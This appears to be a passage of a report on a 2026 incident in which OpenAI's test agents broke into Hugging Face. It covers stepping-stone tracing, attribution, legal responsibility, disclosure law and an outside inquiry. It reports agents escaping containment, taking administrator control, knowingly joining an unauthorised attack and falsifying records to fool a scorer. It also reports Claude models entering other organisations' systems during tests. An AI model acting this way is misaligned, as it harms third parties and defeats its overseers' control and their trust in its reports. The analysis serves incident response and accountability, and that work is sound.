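The owner of a hijacked machine can search its logs for the connection that controlled it, but that connection may come from another victim's machine, and the investigator then has to repeat the search there. An investigator three hops from the start of the chain needs help from every owner in between, and the search can end if just one of them kept no logs.

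The model is even harder to identify from outside. Agents running two different OpenAI models exploited the same weakness to run code on Hugging Face's workers, and a person could have typed the same commands. Which organisation is answerable depends on law and judgement as well as evidence, so people can agree on the answers to the other four questions and still dispute this one.

### Matching the timing of traffic

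Researchers have long called a hijacked intermediate machine a "stepping stone". Zhang and Paxson wrote in *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000) that the earliest work they knew of on detecting one was a 1995 paper by Staniford-Chen and Heberlein. The 1995 method compared the contents of connections by measuring how often each character appeared in successive time periods. Whatever an attacker types into one connection is passed on to the next, so two connections in the same chain should have similar contents. The method fails when the connections are encrypted.

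Zhang and Paxson used timing instead. Their monitor sits on the link between a site, such as a university, and the rest of the internet, where it can see one connection entering the site and another leaving. The method relies on people typing unevenly. About a quarter of keystrokes arrive at least half a second after the previous one, 15 percent at least a second, and 1.6 percent at least ten seconds. A connection that a person is typing into therefore has many pauses. When the attacker presses a key after a pause, the incoming connection becomes active again, and the outgoing one follows almost immediately.

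Two connections probably belong to the same chain if they often resume after a pause at nearly the same time. To apply this rule, the investigator has to decide how long a silence must last to count as a pause, how close together two restarts must be, and how often they must coincide.

In an invented example, a monitor counts one second of silence as a pause and treats restarts within a tenth of a second of each other as a match. Connection A enters the site, while B and C leave it. The table shows when each connection resumed, in seconds.

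| Restart | A (incoming) | B (outgoing) | C (outgoing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.00 | 10.04 | 9.20 |
| Second | 14.30 | 14.35 | 14.27 |
| Third | 21.70 | 21.73 | 19.90 |
| Fourth | 26.10 | 26.15 | 26.16 |

B matches A all four times, while C matches twice, which might be chance. Two refinements by Zhang and Paxson separate the pairs further. The first uses order, since keystrokes travelling along a chain should always reach its connections in the same order. B always resumes after A, but C resumes once before A and once after. The monitor must treat each direction of traffic separately, because the target's output travels back in the opposite order. The second refinement gives weight to consecutive matches, like B's, because accidental matches are more likely to be scattered.

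The monitor also has to reduce the number of comparisons. The University of California, Berkeley, had about 20,000 interactive connections on an average day, which makes nearly 200 million possible pairs. Zhang and Paxson discard a pair if both connections run in the same direction, provided the monitor covers every route into the site. They also discard a pair if the connection that started first ended first, because the connection nearer the attacker should open before the next one and close after it.

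The method performed well on large records of real traffic, but it also found many people connecting through intermediate machines for legitimate reasons. When a match shows that two connections form a chain, the site still has to decide whether the chain was authorized. Attackers can also defeat the method by adding long delays. Zhang and Paxson accepted this because they aimed to make evasion inconvenient.

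In *Active Timing-Based Correlation of Perturbed Traffic Flows with Chaff Packets* (2005), Peng, Ning and colleagues later considered more determined evasion, in which attackers alter the timing of their traffic and add meaningless packets to it. In their method, the defender slightly changes the timing of one connection to create a recognisable pattern, called a watermark, and then looks for that pattern in other connections.

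Zhang and Paxson also describe how their method could help after an attack. The victim contacts the site the attack came from, and that site searches its stored traffic for the matching incoming connection. This gives the address of the previous machine in the chain. If that machine belongs to someone else, its owner has to do the same.

### Instructions left in public files

These methods were designed for live connections, but the July agents controlled Hugging Face's workers partly by leaving instructions in a public dataset, which the workers checked every five seconds. Neither paper tests this arrangement. Timing would be a poor guide to it, but this is an inference from how the methods work, not a published result.

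The first difficulty is delay. An instruction could wait several seconds for a worker to fetch it, and the results could wait hours for an agent to collect them. These waits would frustrate a person at a keyboard, which is the effect Zhang and Paxson hoped for, but an agent can do something else in the meantime.

The workers also checked the dataset on a fixed schedule, whether or not it held anything new, so the times of their requests revealed little about when an agent had been active. Zhang and Paxson name regular, periodic traffic as one of the few things that can produce false matches. Finally, anyone could read the dataset, so whoever fetched a result had not necessarily requested it.

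Timing might have worked better on the agents' standing connection to the launchpad. A model takes time to produce each command, so an agent's traffic could have pauses much like a person's. But an investigator would have needed to watch traffic on both sides of that machine, and several agents using it at once would have mixed their pauses together.

The owner of a public service may have better evidence than timing. Hugging Face hosted the dataset that carried the instructions, so it could look up which account had uploaded them and from which address. But the trail led to a user's leaked credential and an intermediate machine.

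Some relays publish their records. Crosley describes how the research group Transluce examined the public logs of urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses in a remote browser. Transluce found that agents had been using it since at least 6 March 2026 to reach pages they were blocked from opening directly, and that they had also probed three public data providers for weaknesses. The service hid the agents from the websites they visited, but outsiders could study them months later through its logs. Transluce tied "at least some of this activity" to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The caution is appropriate because many people can use the same service.

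### The match of 20 July

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the intruder had done. It had concluded that an autonomous system of agents carried out the attack, apparently using software built for security research, which was a good guess because the agents were taking a security test. But it did not know who was running the agents or which model they used. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without any. In fact, an AI developer was running its own models with some safeguards switched off.

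OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July.

Two days after the date in the technical report, OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied its agents with software packages. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym. On 27 June, they had also linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was misusing Artifactory. But nothing in the new alert pointed to Hugging Face.

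The link came from a file that the agents had stored with Organization 1, a software-storage company that OpenAI does not name. The file led OpenAI's investigators to the account the agents had been using there. The files the investigators preserved from that account included credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion.

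Hugging Face also reported that, in its own investigation, it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service (the name other machines use to locate it) and had found the same account at Organization 1.

The shared credential doesn't prove a connection, because two unrelated thieves can hold the same one, especially if someone has published it. OpenAI says only that the match made a connection possible. The storage account is more specific, but its login details had also been in a public archive. The hostname is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, because few outsiders would have had reason to know or use OpenAI's internal package service. Together, they left little doubt that the two companies were investigating the same events.

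Even so, the match did not identify the operator. If a criminal had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there, the same hostname could have appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI could rule this out because it had records of the agents' test runs, including their written reasoning. The companies settled the question by comparing evidence, without having to trace the attack back through the dataset, the leaked accounts and the Modal-hosted machine.

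SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, warned that an admission like OpenAI's also advertises how capable a company's models are, and advised readers to treat OpenAI's framing as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. Hugging Face's reconstruction and the review by Wijk and colleagues now provide much of that corroboration. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts for the review, so outsiders still depend on the company for finer details, such as which model took which action.

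OpenAI's description of the models has also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. A week later, it said that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype could still be more capable, since models of similar size can differ in ability.

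A later event inside OpenAI shows why a credential cannot identify the model using it. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, along with the code for using it, and then made themselves administrators. Anyone who assumed that tokens signed with the same key came from the same intruder would have blamed the wrong model and the wrong test run.

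Victims may need the operator's records to identify an intruder, even when nobody is trying to hide. Crosley reports that on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity, OpenAI discovered that one of them had entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June.

### Errors and conflicting accounts

Dubach suggests classifying each statement about the July intrusion as confirmed by named evidence, assessed by a named source, unknown, or corrected by a later statement. This is useful because early claims about ownership were often imprecise and kept circulating after they had been corrected.

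In the first version of its timeline, Hugging Face described the launchpad as a public sandbox on another provider's infrastructure but did not say who ran it. On 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym. The official CyberGym software does not provide the open entry point that the agents used. Hugging Face also said that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. Crosley's article, updated on 1 October, still calls the launchpad "the public CyberGym code-execution harness", which readers could easily take to mean that CyberGym's developers were running it. Anyone can install and modify a copy of a program, so its name doesn't identify who operates it.

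Some reports confused the provider with its customer. Fortune wrote on 29 July that Modal had said OpenAI's agent "also accessed its systems". But Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, had blamed only a customer's open entry point in his statement to Reuters, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Fortune's readers might think that every Modal customer was at risk.

The two companies' timelines also disagree about when the agents first ran commands on the launchpad, with Hugging Face giving a time several hours earlier. OpenAI probably missed the earliest activity or could not confirm it. Wijk and colleagues note that the data OpenAI gave them lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Someone else could have sent the early commands, since the application accepted code from anyone, but this is unlikely because OpenAI's agents were already sharing instructions for taking it over. The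 first administrator-level command in Hugging Face's timeline, which noze quotes, also printed a marker beginning with two Zs, like some of the labels the agents used on their message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of some of their records, so investigators had to check each transcript against other evidence before relying on it.

Accounts of the Mercor breach differ on whether the attacker was Lapsus$ or TeamPCP. Both names could be right, because one group can steal credentials and another can buy them, receive them from a partner, or find them and use them first. An extortion group can also claim a theft it did not commit. The public evidence doesn't show who used the stolen credentials inside Mercor, so Lapsus$'s claim and TeamPCP's link to LiteLLM are best treated as concerning different stages of the chain.

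### Intent and responsibility

Once OpenAI had identified its models, people began to argue about whether anyone had committed a crime. On 3 August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked on Schneier on Security why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. He called the case another "experiment that escaped the lab", like the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a student released in 1988. He also suggested that the same act by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

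One reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in the Morris case and would find it harder here. The reader thought OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law was not written to cover. The cases do differ on intent. Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, even if he misjudged the consequences, but OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet. Another reader argued that the law would apply if Hugging Face had posted terms or warnings against unauthorised access. Such warnings would help show that the access was unauthorised, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

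Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks. Crosley quotes an example from OpenAI's August account, in which an agent reasoned that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a deadline of six minutes. This is good evidence that at least some agents could identify the limit they were crossing. It doesn't establish a general wish to do harm, and Dubach cautions against reading a human-like motive into their actions. The agents' reasoning also does little to identify a defendant, since people chose the agents' goal, tools and permissions but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

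Lawyers and commentators have therefore disagreed about how existing law would apply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the reported actions would probably have broken the US act if a human had carried them out, but no individual directed them. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, likewise calls the intrusion a likely federal crime with "no obvious defendant". Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too, because the relevant act dates from 1990. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offence.

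The question extends beyond OpenAI. In the legal briefing *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note that Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. They ask whether a company could be liable under the US act when an autonomous agent breaks in.

Much of the argument depends on whether OpenAI was reckless, which broadly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Above the Law, a legal news site, thinks OpenAI's test lacked the marks of criminal recklessness, because developers routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, much as car makers crash cars to test them, and OpenAI had taken steps to contain the agents. The site concedes that this is little comfort to the company the agents broke into. It also notes that in June the White House told prosecutors to prioritize cases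 against anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That phrase most naturally describes someone who uses agents in order to break in, which OpenAI did not do, though a prosecutor might read it more broadly.

In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo argues that OpenAI had a warning. The paper that introduced ExploitGym, which has OpenAI staff among its authors, reported in May that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. GPT-5.5 obtained 210 flags in those tests, but 90 did not count because it had used a different weakness from the one assigned. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen some departure from the rules. The results are weaker evidence that it should have expected an attack on another company, because finding a second flaw in the test software is a much smaller step.

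OpenAI's technical report describes a stronger warning. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, the staff on call investigated the misuse of Artifactory and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and security tests resumed two days later. In OpenAI's defence, it had rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential that the agents had exploited and blocked the flaws it knew of, but the agents then found a new one. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' message board was. The published account shows that different teams held different parts of the evidence, so a charge of recklessness could depend on whether any one person knew enough to understand the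 risk.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said of OpenAI that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Delangue's opinion is relevant to whether OpenAI meant harm, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

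A company can be answerable for an attack it did not intend. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* (2026), argues that AI developers can be responsible for what their models do even without full control over them. On that basis, the most convincing view is that OpenAI is answerable for the attack itself. Modal's customer left an application open and Hugging Face had weaknesses, but OpenAI chose the test, removed the safeguards and was the only party able to supervise the agents from the start. Saunders accepts that OpenAI had to switch off safety systems to measure what its models could do, but objects that it did not have to switch off monitoring too. OpenAI has since said that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

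## Who must be told, and when

Being answerable for an attack does not settle when a company must report it, or to whom. In a chain of intrusions, each organisation may owe information to four different audiences:

- Affected parties, such as the owner of the next system or the holder of a stolen credential, who need to know which access to cancel.
- Regulators, who may set a deadline and usually want a formal report.
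- The maker of any flawed software that the attacker used, who needs technical detail and time to prepare a fix.
- The public, which includes victims whom nobody has identified yet.

When only one company is breached, these disclosures can often follow a sensible order. This is harder in a chain of breaches because the flaw, the stolen data and the evidence belong to different organisations.

### How the disclosures conflict

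The flaws exploited at Hugging Face in the July 2026 intrusion were in its own service. It had closed them by 16 July, so it could describe how the intruder got in without endangering anyone else. OpenAI's agents had escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a product that many other organisations run. On 21 July, OpenAI referred only to "internally hosted third-party software" and said it was working with the supplier on a fix. It named Artifactory a week later. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the maker, JFrog, had by then confirmed a fix. According to Willison, the notes for JFrog's new release credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. Naming the product earlier would have helped its other users look for signs of an attack, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

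Public notice can also reach people whom a private warning would miss. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion, so it could not have contacted OpenAI as the responsible party. OpenAI got in touch only after reading the public notice. The notice also advised all Hugging Face users to replace their access tokens, because the company was still working out whose data the intruder had reached.

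But a public account of a breach can harm a company that was not breached. After Hugging Face published its first detailed timeline, Modal had to explain that its own platform had not been breached.

A confidential report to a regulator avoids that problem, but the next victim may learn nothing from it.

### The public record of July and August 2026

| Date | Source | What it disclosed | Audience |
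|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | A flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens | JFrog |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | Public |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its agents' likely involvement | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models' responsibility for the intrusion | Public |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline, with the launchpad's host unnamed | Public |
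| 28 July | OpenAI | The name Artifactory, and the use of four accounts on four unnamed services | Public |
| 28 July | Modal's chief technology officer | The use of a customer's open application | Reuters and Axios |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A clarification that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised | Public |
| 30 July | Hugging Face | A correction that an unknown third party had set up the application | Public |
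| 26 August | OpenAI | A technical report covering events from April to July | Public |

The first entry records a flaw reported to JFrog, not a warning about the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and the company reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. OpenAI says the agents then used a separate, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from 8 July. The report to JFrog was prompt, but it could not have protected Hugging Face, which was not part of that exchange.

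Hugging Face almost certainly published its timeline on 27 July. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), published on Tuesday 28 July, says the timeline came out on Monday. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives 29 July, but her earlier article gives 27 July. Modal's written statement is undated, but it must have followed the first version of the timeline, because it says the timeline names Modal and the first version did not.

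OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion the same day it connected its agents to it, and told the public the next day. Most of the delay came earlier, while OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". The second wording is fairer, since one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

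Several parties remained unnamed after the technical report, including the customer who ran the open application on Modal, the software-storage company called Organization 1, and the user whose account there the agents took over. OpenAI had said in its 28 July update that the agents used one of the four outside accounts as a relay and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has not identified the services that hosted them. It also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had accessed in other tests.

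There are good reasons to withhold such names. Publicly naming a small company that left an application open could attract more attackers before it closes the gap, and a provider normally owes its customers confidentiality. But if the name is withheld, other people who sent code to the application may not know that intruders controlled the machine for days. OpenAI promised to notify "service owners directly". That phrase covers the company that runs a service, which would then have to warn the person whose account the agents had used.

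### Intrusions that took months to come to light

In June 2026, an agent running an OpenAI research model entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' or clients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). This was separate from the July intrusion, and nothing published suggests that it led to a breach at another organisation.

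The agent entered on 18 June, and OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Crosley's account, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access, on 11 August, and another 30 to tell the agency. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) summarised this as OpenAI having waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, a period that includes the time before OpenAI knew about it.

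The 54 days reflect poor monitoring, and the 30 days reflect a slow decision or investigation. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had read, but it could have first sent a short warning with the date and the name of the portal. Services Australia could then have searched its own logs while OpenAI finished its review.

The Australian public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers emails and text messages that show delays within the government too.

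After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' security tests, choosing those in which the model might have had internet access. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It had missed a fourth case, which it discovered only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system during a test in January 2026.

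Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found them while gathering records requested by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it has notified the affected parties.

The January case may have involved personal data. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of SecurityWeek's report, says the model obtained credentials, gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, apparently treating all this as authorised by the test. If the victim had not noticed the intrusion, it could not have warned the people concerned until Anthropic contacted it at least seven months later.

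### What starts each legal deadline

Reporting deadlines start at different points under different laws. Most start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so an unnoticed intrusion can go unreported for months without breaking a deadline. The table covers the main European and American rules that could apply when a breach spreads between cloud and AI companies.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Time limit | Position in December 2026 |
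|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that decide how personal data is used, to a data protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | In force since 2018 |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors, to a national cybersecurity authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
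| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and ENISA | Awareness of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, with a final report later | Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | Began in August 2025; enforcement powers followed a year later |
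| SEC rule on Form 8-K | Companies that report to the US securities regulator, in a public filing | The company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | In effect since December 2023 |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations, to the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Depends on a final rule, which CISA had aimed to issue in May 2026 |
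| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not require an organisation to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, so it can investigate briefly before the 72-hour reporting deadline starts to run. It can then send its report in stages. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell them without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches.

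Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on a customer's behalf must also tell that customer of a breach without undue delay, though the law sets no number of hours. The customer normally has 72 hours from receiving that notice to make its own report. In a case like the Drift theft, a European customer that first learned on 20 August of a theft on 8 August would have had until 23 August to report it.

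NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, covers cloud providers among others. Its first reporting deadline is short because authorities want an early warning before the organisation knows the cause. Its definition of a significant incident includes events that can cause considerable damage to other people or organisations, which makes it unusually relevant when attackers use one breached provider to reach others.

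The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began too late for the July intrusion. If the same events happened now, JFrog might have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, and a final report within 14 days after a fix became available. The Act lets the authorities delay passing on details of an unrepaired flaw to limit the danger of circulating them. It is unclear whether the duty would cover agents acting on their own, because the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor" who lacks the system owner's permission. OpenAI owned the Artifactory system that its agents attacked, and nobody at the company meant harm.

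Article 55 of the AI Act leaves the deadline vague. OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice under which companies agree to file a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Counted from 20 July, that period would have ended on 25 July. The Act generally excludes research on models that are not yet on the market, so OpenAI could argue that its internal prototype is exempt. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. A separate reporting duty in Article 73 allows up to 15 days in most cases, but it applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems.

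The SEC's deadline starts running later than the others, when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can postpone disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on reporting incidents in critical infrastructure, also sets a deadline, but its reporting requirements do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. A company in a sector such as energy or healthcare should check the status of that rule before relying on the 72-hour deadline.

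### Why the July intrusion fell outside California's AI law

SB 53 looks like the law best suited to the July events, since it was written for companies like OpenAI. According to CalMatters (2025), developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or injury. The text reproduced by CounselStack requires a report to include whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, so the law could still apply even though OpenAI was only running a test.

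Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July agents did try to falsify records of their work, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

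If the intrusion had qualified, the deadline would have depended on when the 15 days began. Under the law, they begin at discovery, so if OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August. The Assembly's analysis instead describes the period as 15 days from the incident, which would have ended on 26 July if counted from the agents' entry into Hugging Face on 11 July.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion even though SB 53 did not require it to. It has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena, in a commentary first published by the legal site Lawfare, also argue that the incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. A lower reporting threshold would help the state, but it would not necessarily help a future victim like Hugging Face, because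 SB 53 sends incident reports to a government office and a victim needs the information sooner and in more detail.

No rule in the table clearly requires a company whose agent breaks into an organisation to tell that organisation. The GDPR, NIS2 and CIRCIA put duties mainly on the organisation whose data or services were affected. The AI Act and SB 53 require the developer to report to an authority. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia therefore depended heavily on its own judgement, unless a contract or another law required it.

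### A launchpad owner who lost no data

Suppose a small company runs an open application on rented cloud servers, as Modal's customer did. Agents take control of it and use it to attack someone else. They copy none of the company's data, and its service keeps running. The company holds the logs that the next victim needs, but most of the laws would not require it to contact anyone:

- Under the GDPR, it has nothing to report if the machine held no personal data. If the machine did hold some, access alone could count as a breach even if the agents copied nothing.
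- NIS2 might require a report, because the hijacked machine helped to damage another organisation. But the law generally exempts small companies, and many test applications would fall outside its listed sectors. The EU's more detailed thresholds for cloud providers concentrate on outages, financial loss and compromised data, so a provider whose isolation held might have no duty either.
- The Cyber Resilience Act would apply only if the company made the software as a product for the EU market and the incident met the Act's tests.
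- Article 55 of the AI Act and SB 53 concern developers of advanced models, so they would not apply.
- The SEC rule would cover a listed company only if the misuse were material to investors, which is unlikely for a minor test application.
- CIRCIA is limited to critical infrastructure, and CISA's proposed rule looks for substantial effects on the reporting organisation. The proposal does count break-ins that come through a compromised cloud provider, but that would apply to the next victim.

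The owner might still have a duty to report the attack under its contract with the cloud provider or under a national law that the table leaves out. It also has a practical reason to report it, since the attack appears to come from its machine. But the organisation with the best evidence about a hop can easily have the weakest legal duty to share it.

### How delays add up along a chain

A notification deadline that seems short can add up to a long delay when warnings pass from one company to the next. Suppose company A discovers a breach and takes 72 hours to warn company B, B takes another 72 hours to warn C, and C takes another 72 hours to warn D. D learns of the breach nine days after A discovered it.

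This example optimistically assumes that each company understands the problem as soon as the warning arrives. If each of the three first needs four days to become reasonably certain, the total rises to 3 × (4 + 3), or 21 days, and every company could still claim to have acted within 72 hours of becoming aware.

The July agents moved much faster than that. They took control of the Modal customer's machine on 9 July and were inside Hugging Face two days later. If the customer had sent a warning on 9 July and it had taken nine days to arrive, it would have reached Hugging Face on 18 July, five days after the intrusion ended.

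The 72-hour limits in the GDPR, NIS2 and CIRCIA apply to reports to authorities, and no law in the table sets such a limit for a warning from one victim to the next. Companies that adopt the same limit in their contracts create the nine-day delay in a chain of four organisations, though they may believe they are following a strict standard. It would be better for the first company to immediately warn every party it can identify, even if it knows only which credential or address is involved.

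### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

Most of these reporting duties rely on a company to describe its own failure. OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of the July evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR reviewed it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models under control. Forlini reported in August that OpenAI had asked the two organisations for the review, which ran to 91 pages.

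The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August to ask how the company had assembled the data it gave them and to run more experiments. After they pointed out gaps in a second draft, OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and supplied a fuller set of the agents' transcripts. The extra access let them correct at least one mistake. They had thought a label in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

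OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's systems, the company's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the inquiry about what the agents did and why, but very little about when OpenAI's staff should have understood the danger or whom they should have told.

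The terms also let OpenAI remove any information that was not public, except the general scope and conditions of the investigators' work. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report had contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

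These conditions leave the inquiry open to the criticism that it was not fully independent. The company under examination invited the investigators, chose the period, supplied the evidence and could delete parts of the findings. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. The investigators also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues say that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction.

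The investigators reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report points out. The content gives this some support, since the finding that agents knowingly joined an attack outside their task does not flatter OpenAI. The investigators deserve credit for their admission about judgement calls, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been blunter.

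The inquiry is therefore most reliable on the agents' behaviour, because the investigators could compare more than a thousand transcripts with the message board. It does not verify OpenAI's account of its own response, because the investigators did not see the company's technical report before publication and confirming its claims was outside their remit. Hugging Face's records can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but OpenAI is the only source for when its staff noticed the earlier warnings.

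## Responding when the incident spans several organisations

Hugging Face cut the July 2026 intruders off from its network on 13 July. OpenAI did not begin shutting down the test they came from until 19 July, and earlier that day its agents had broken further into OpenAI's own systems. Each company was responding to the part of the attack it could see. The table shows what each organisation in the chain could see and stop.

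| Organisation | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test runs, the agents' reasoning and their message board | The agents themselves |
| Modal | Which customer was renting the launchpad, and when it connected to other systems | The machine |
| Modal's customer | The code that people submitted to its application | Public access to the application |
| Organization 1 | Logins and uploads to the storage account | That account |
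| Hugging Face | Uploads, and activity on its workers and private network | Access to its own systems, and the tokens it had issued |

Only OpenAI could stop the agents everywhere at once, and until 20 July it did not know they had attacked Hugging Face.

### The alerts at OpenAI

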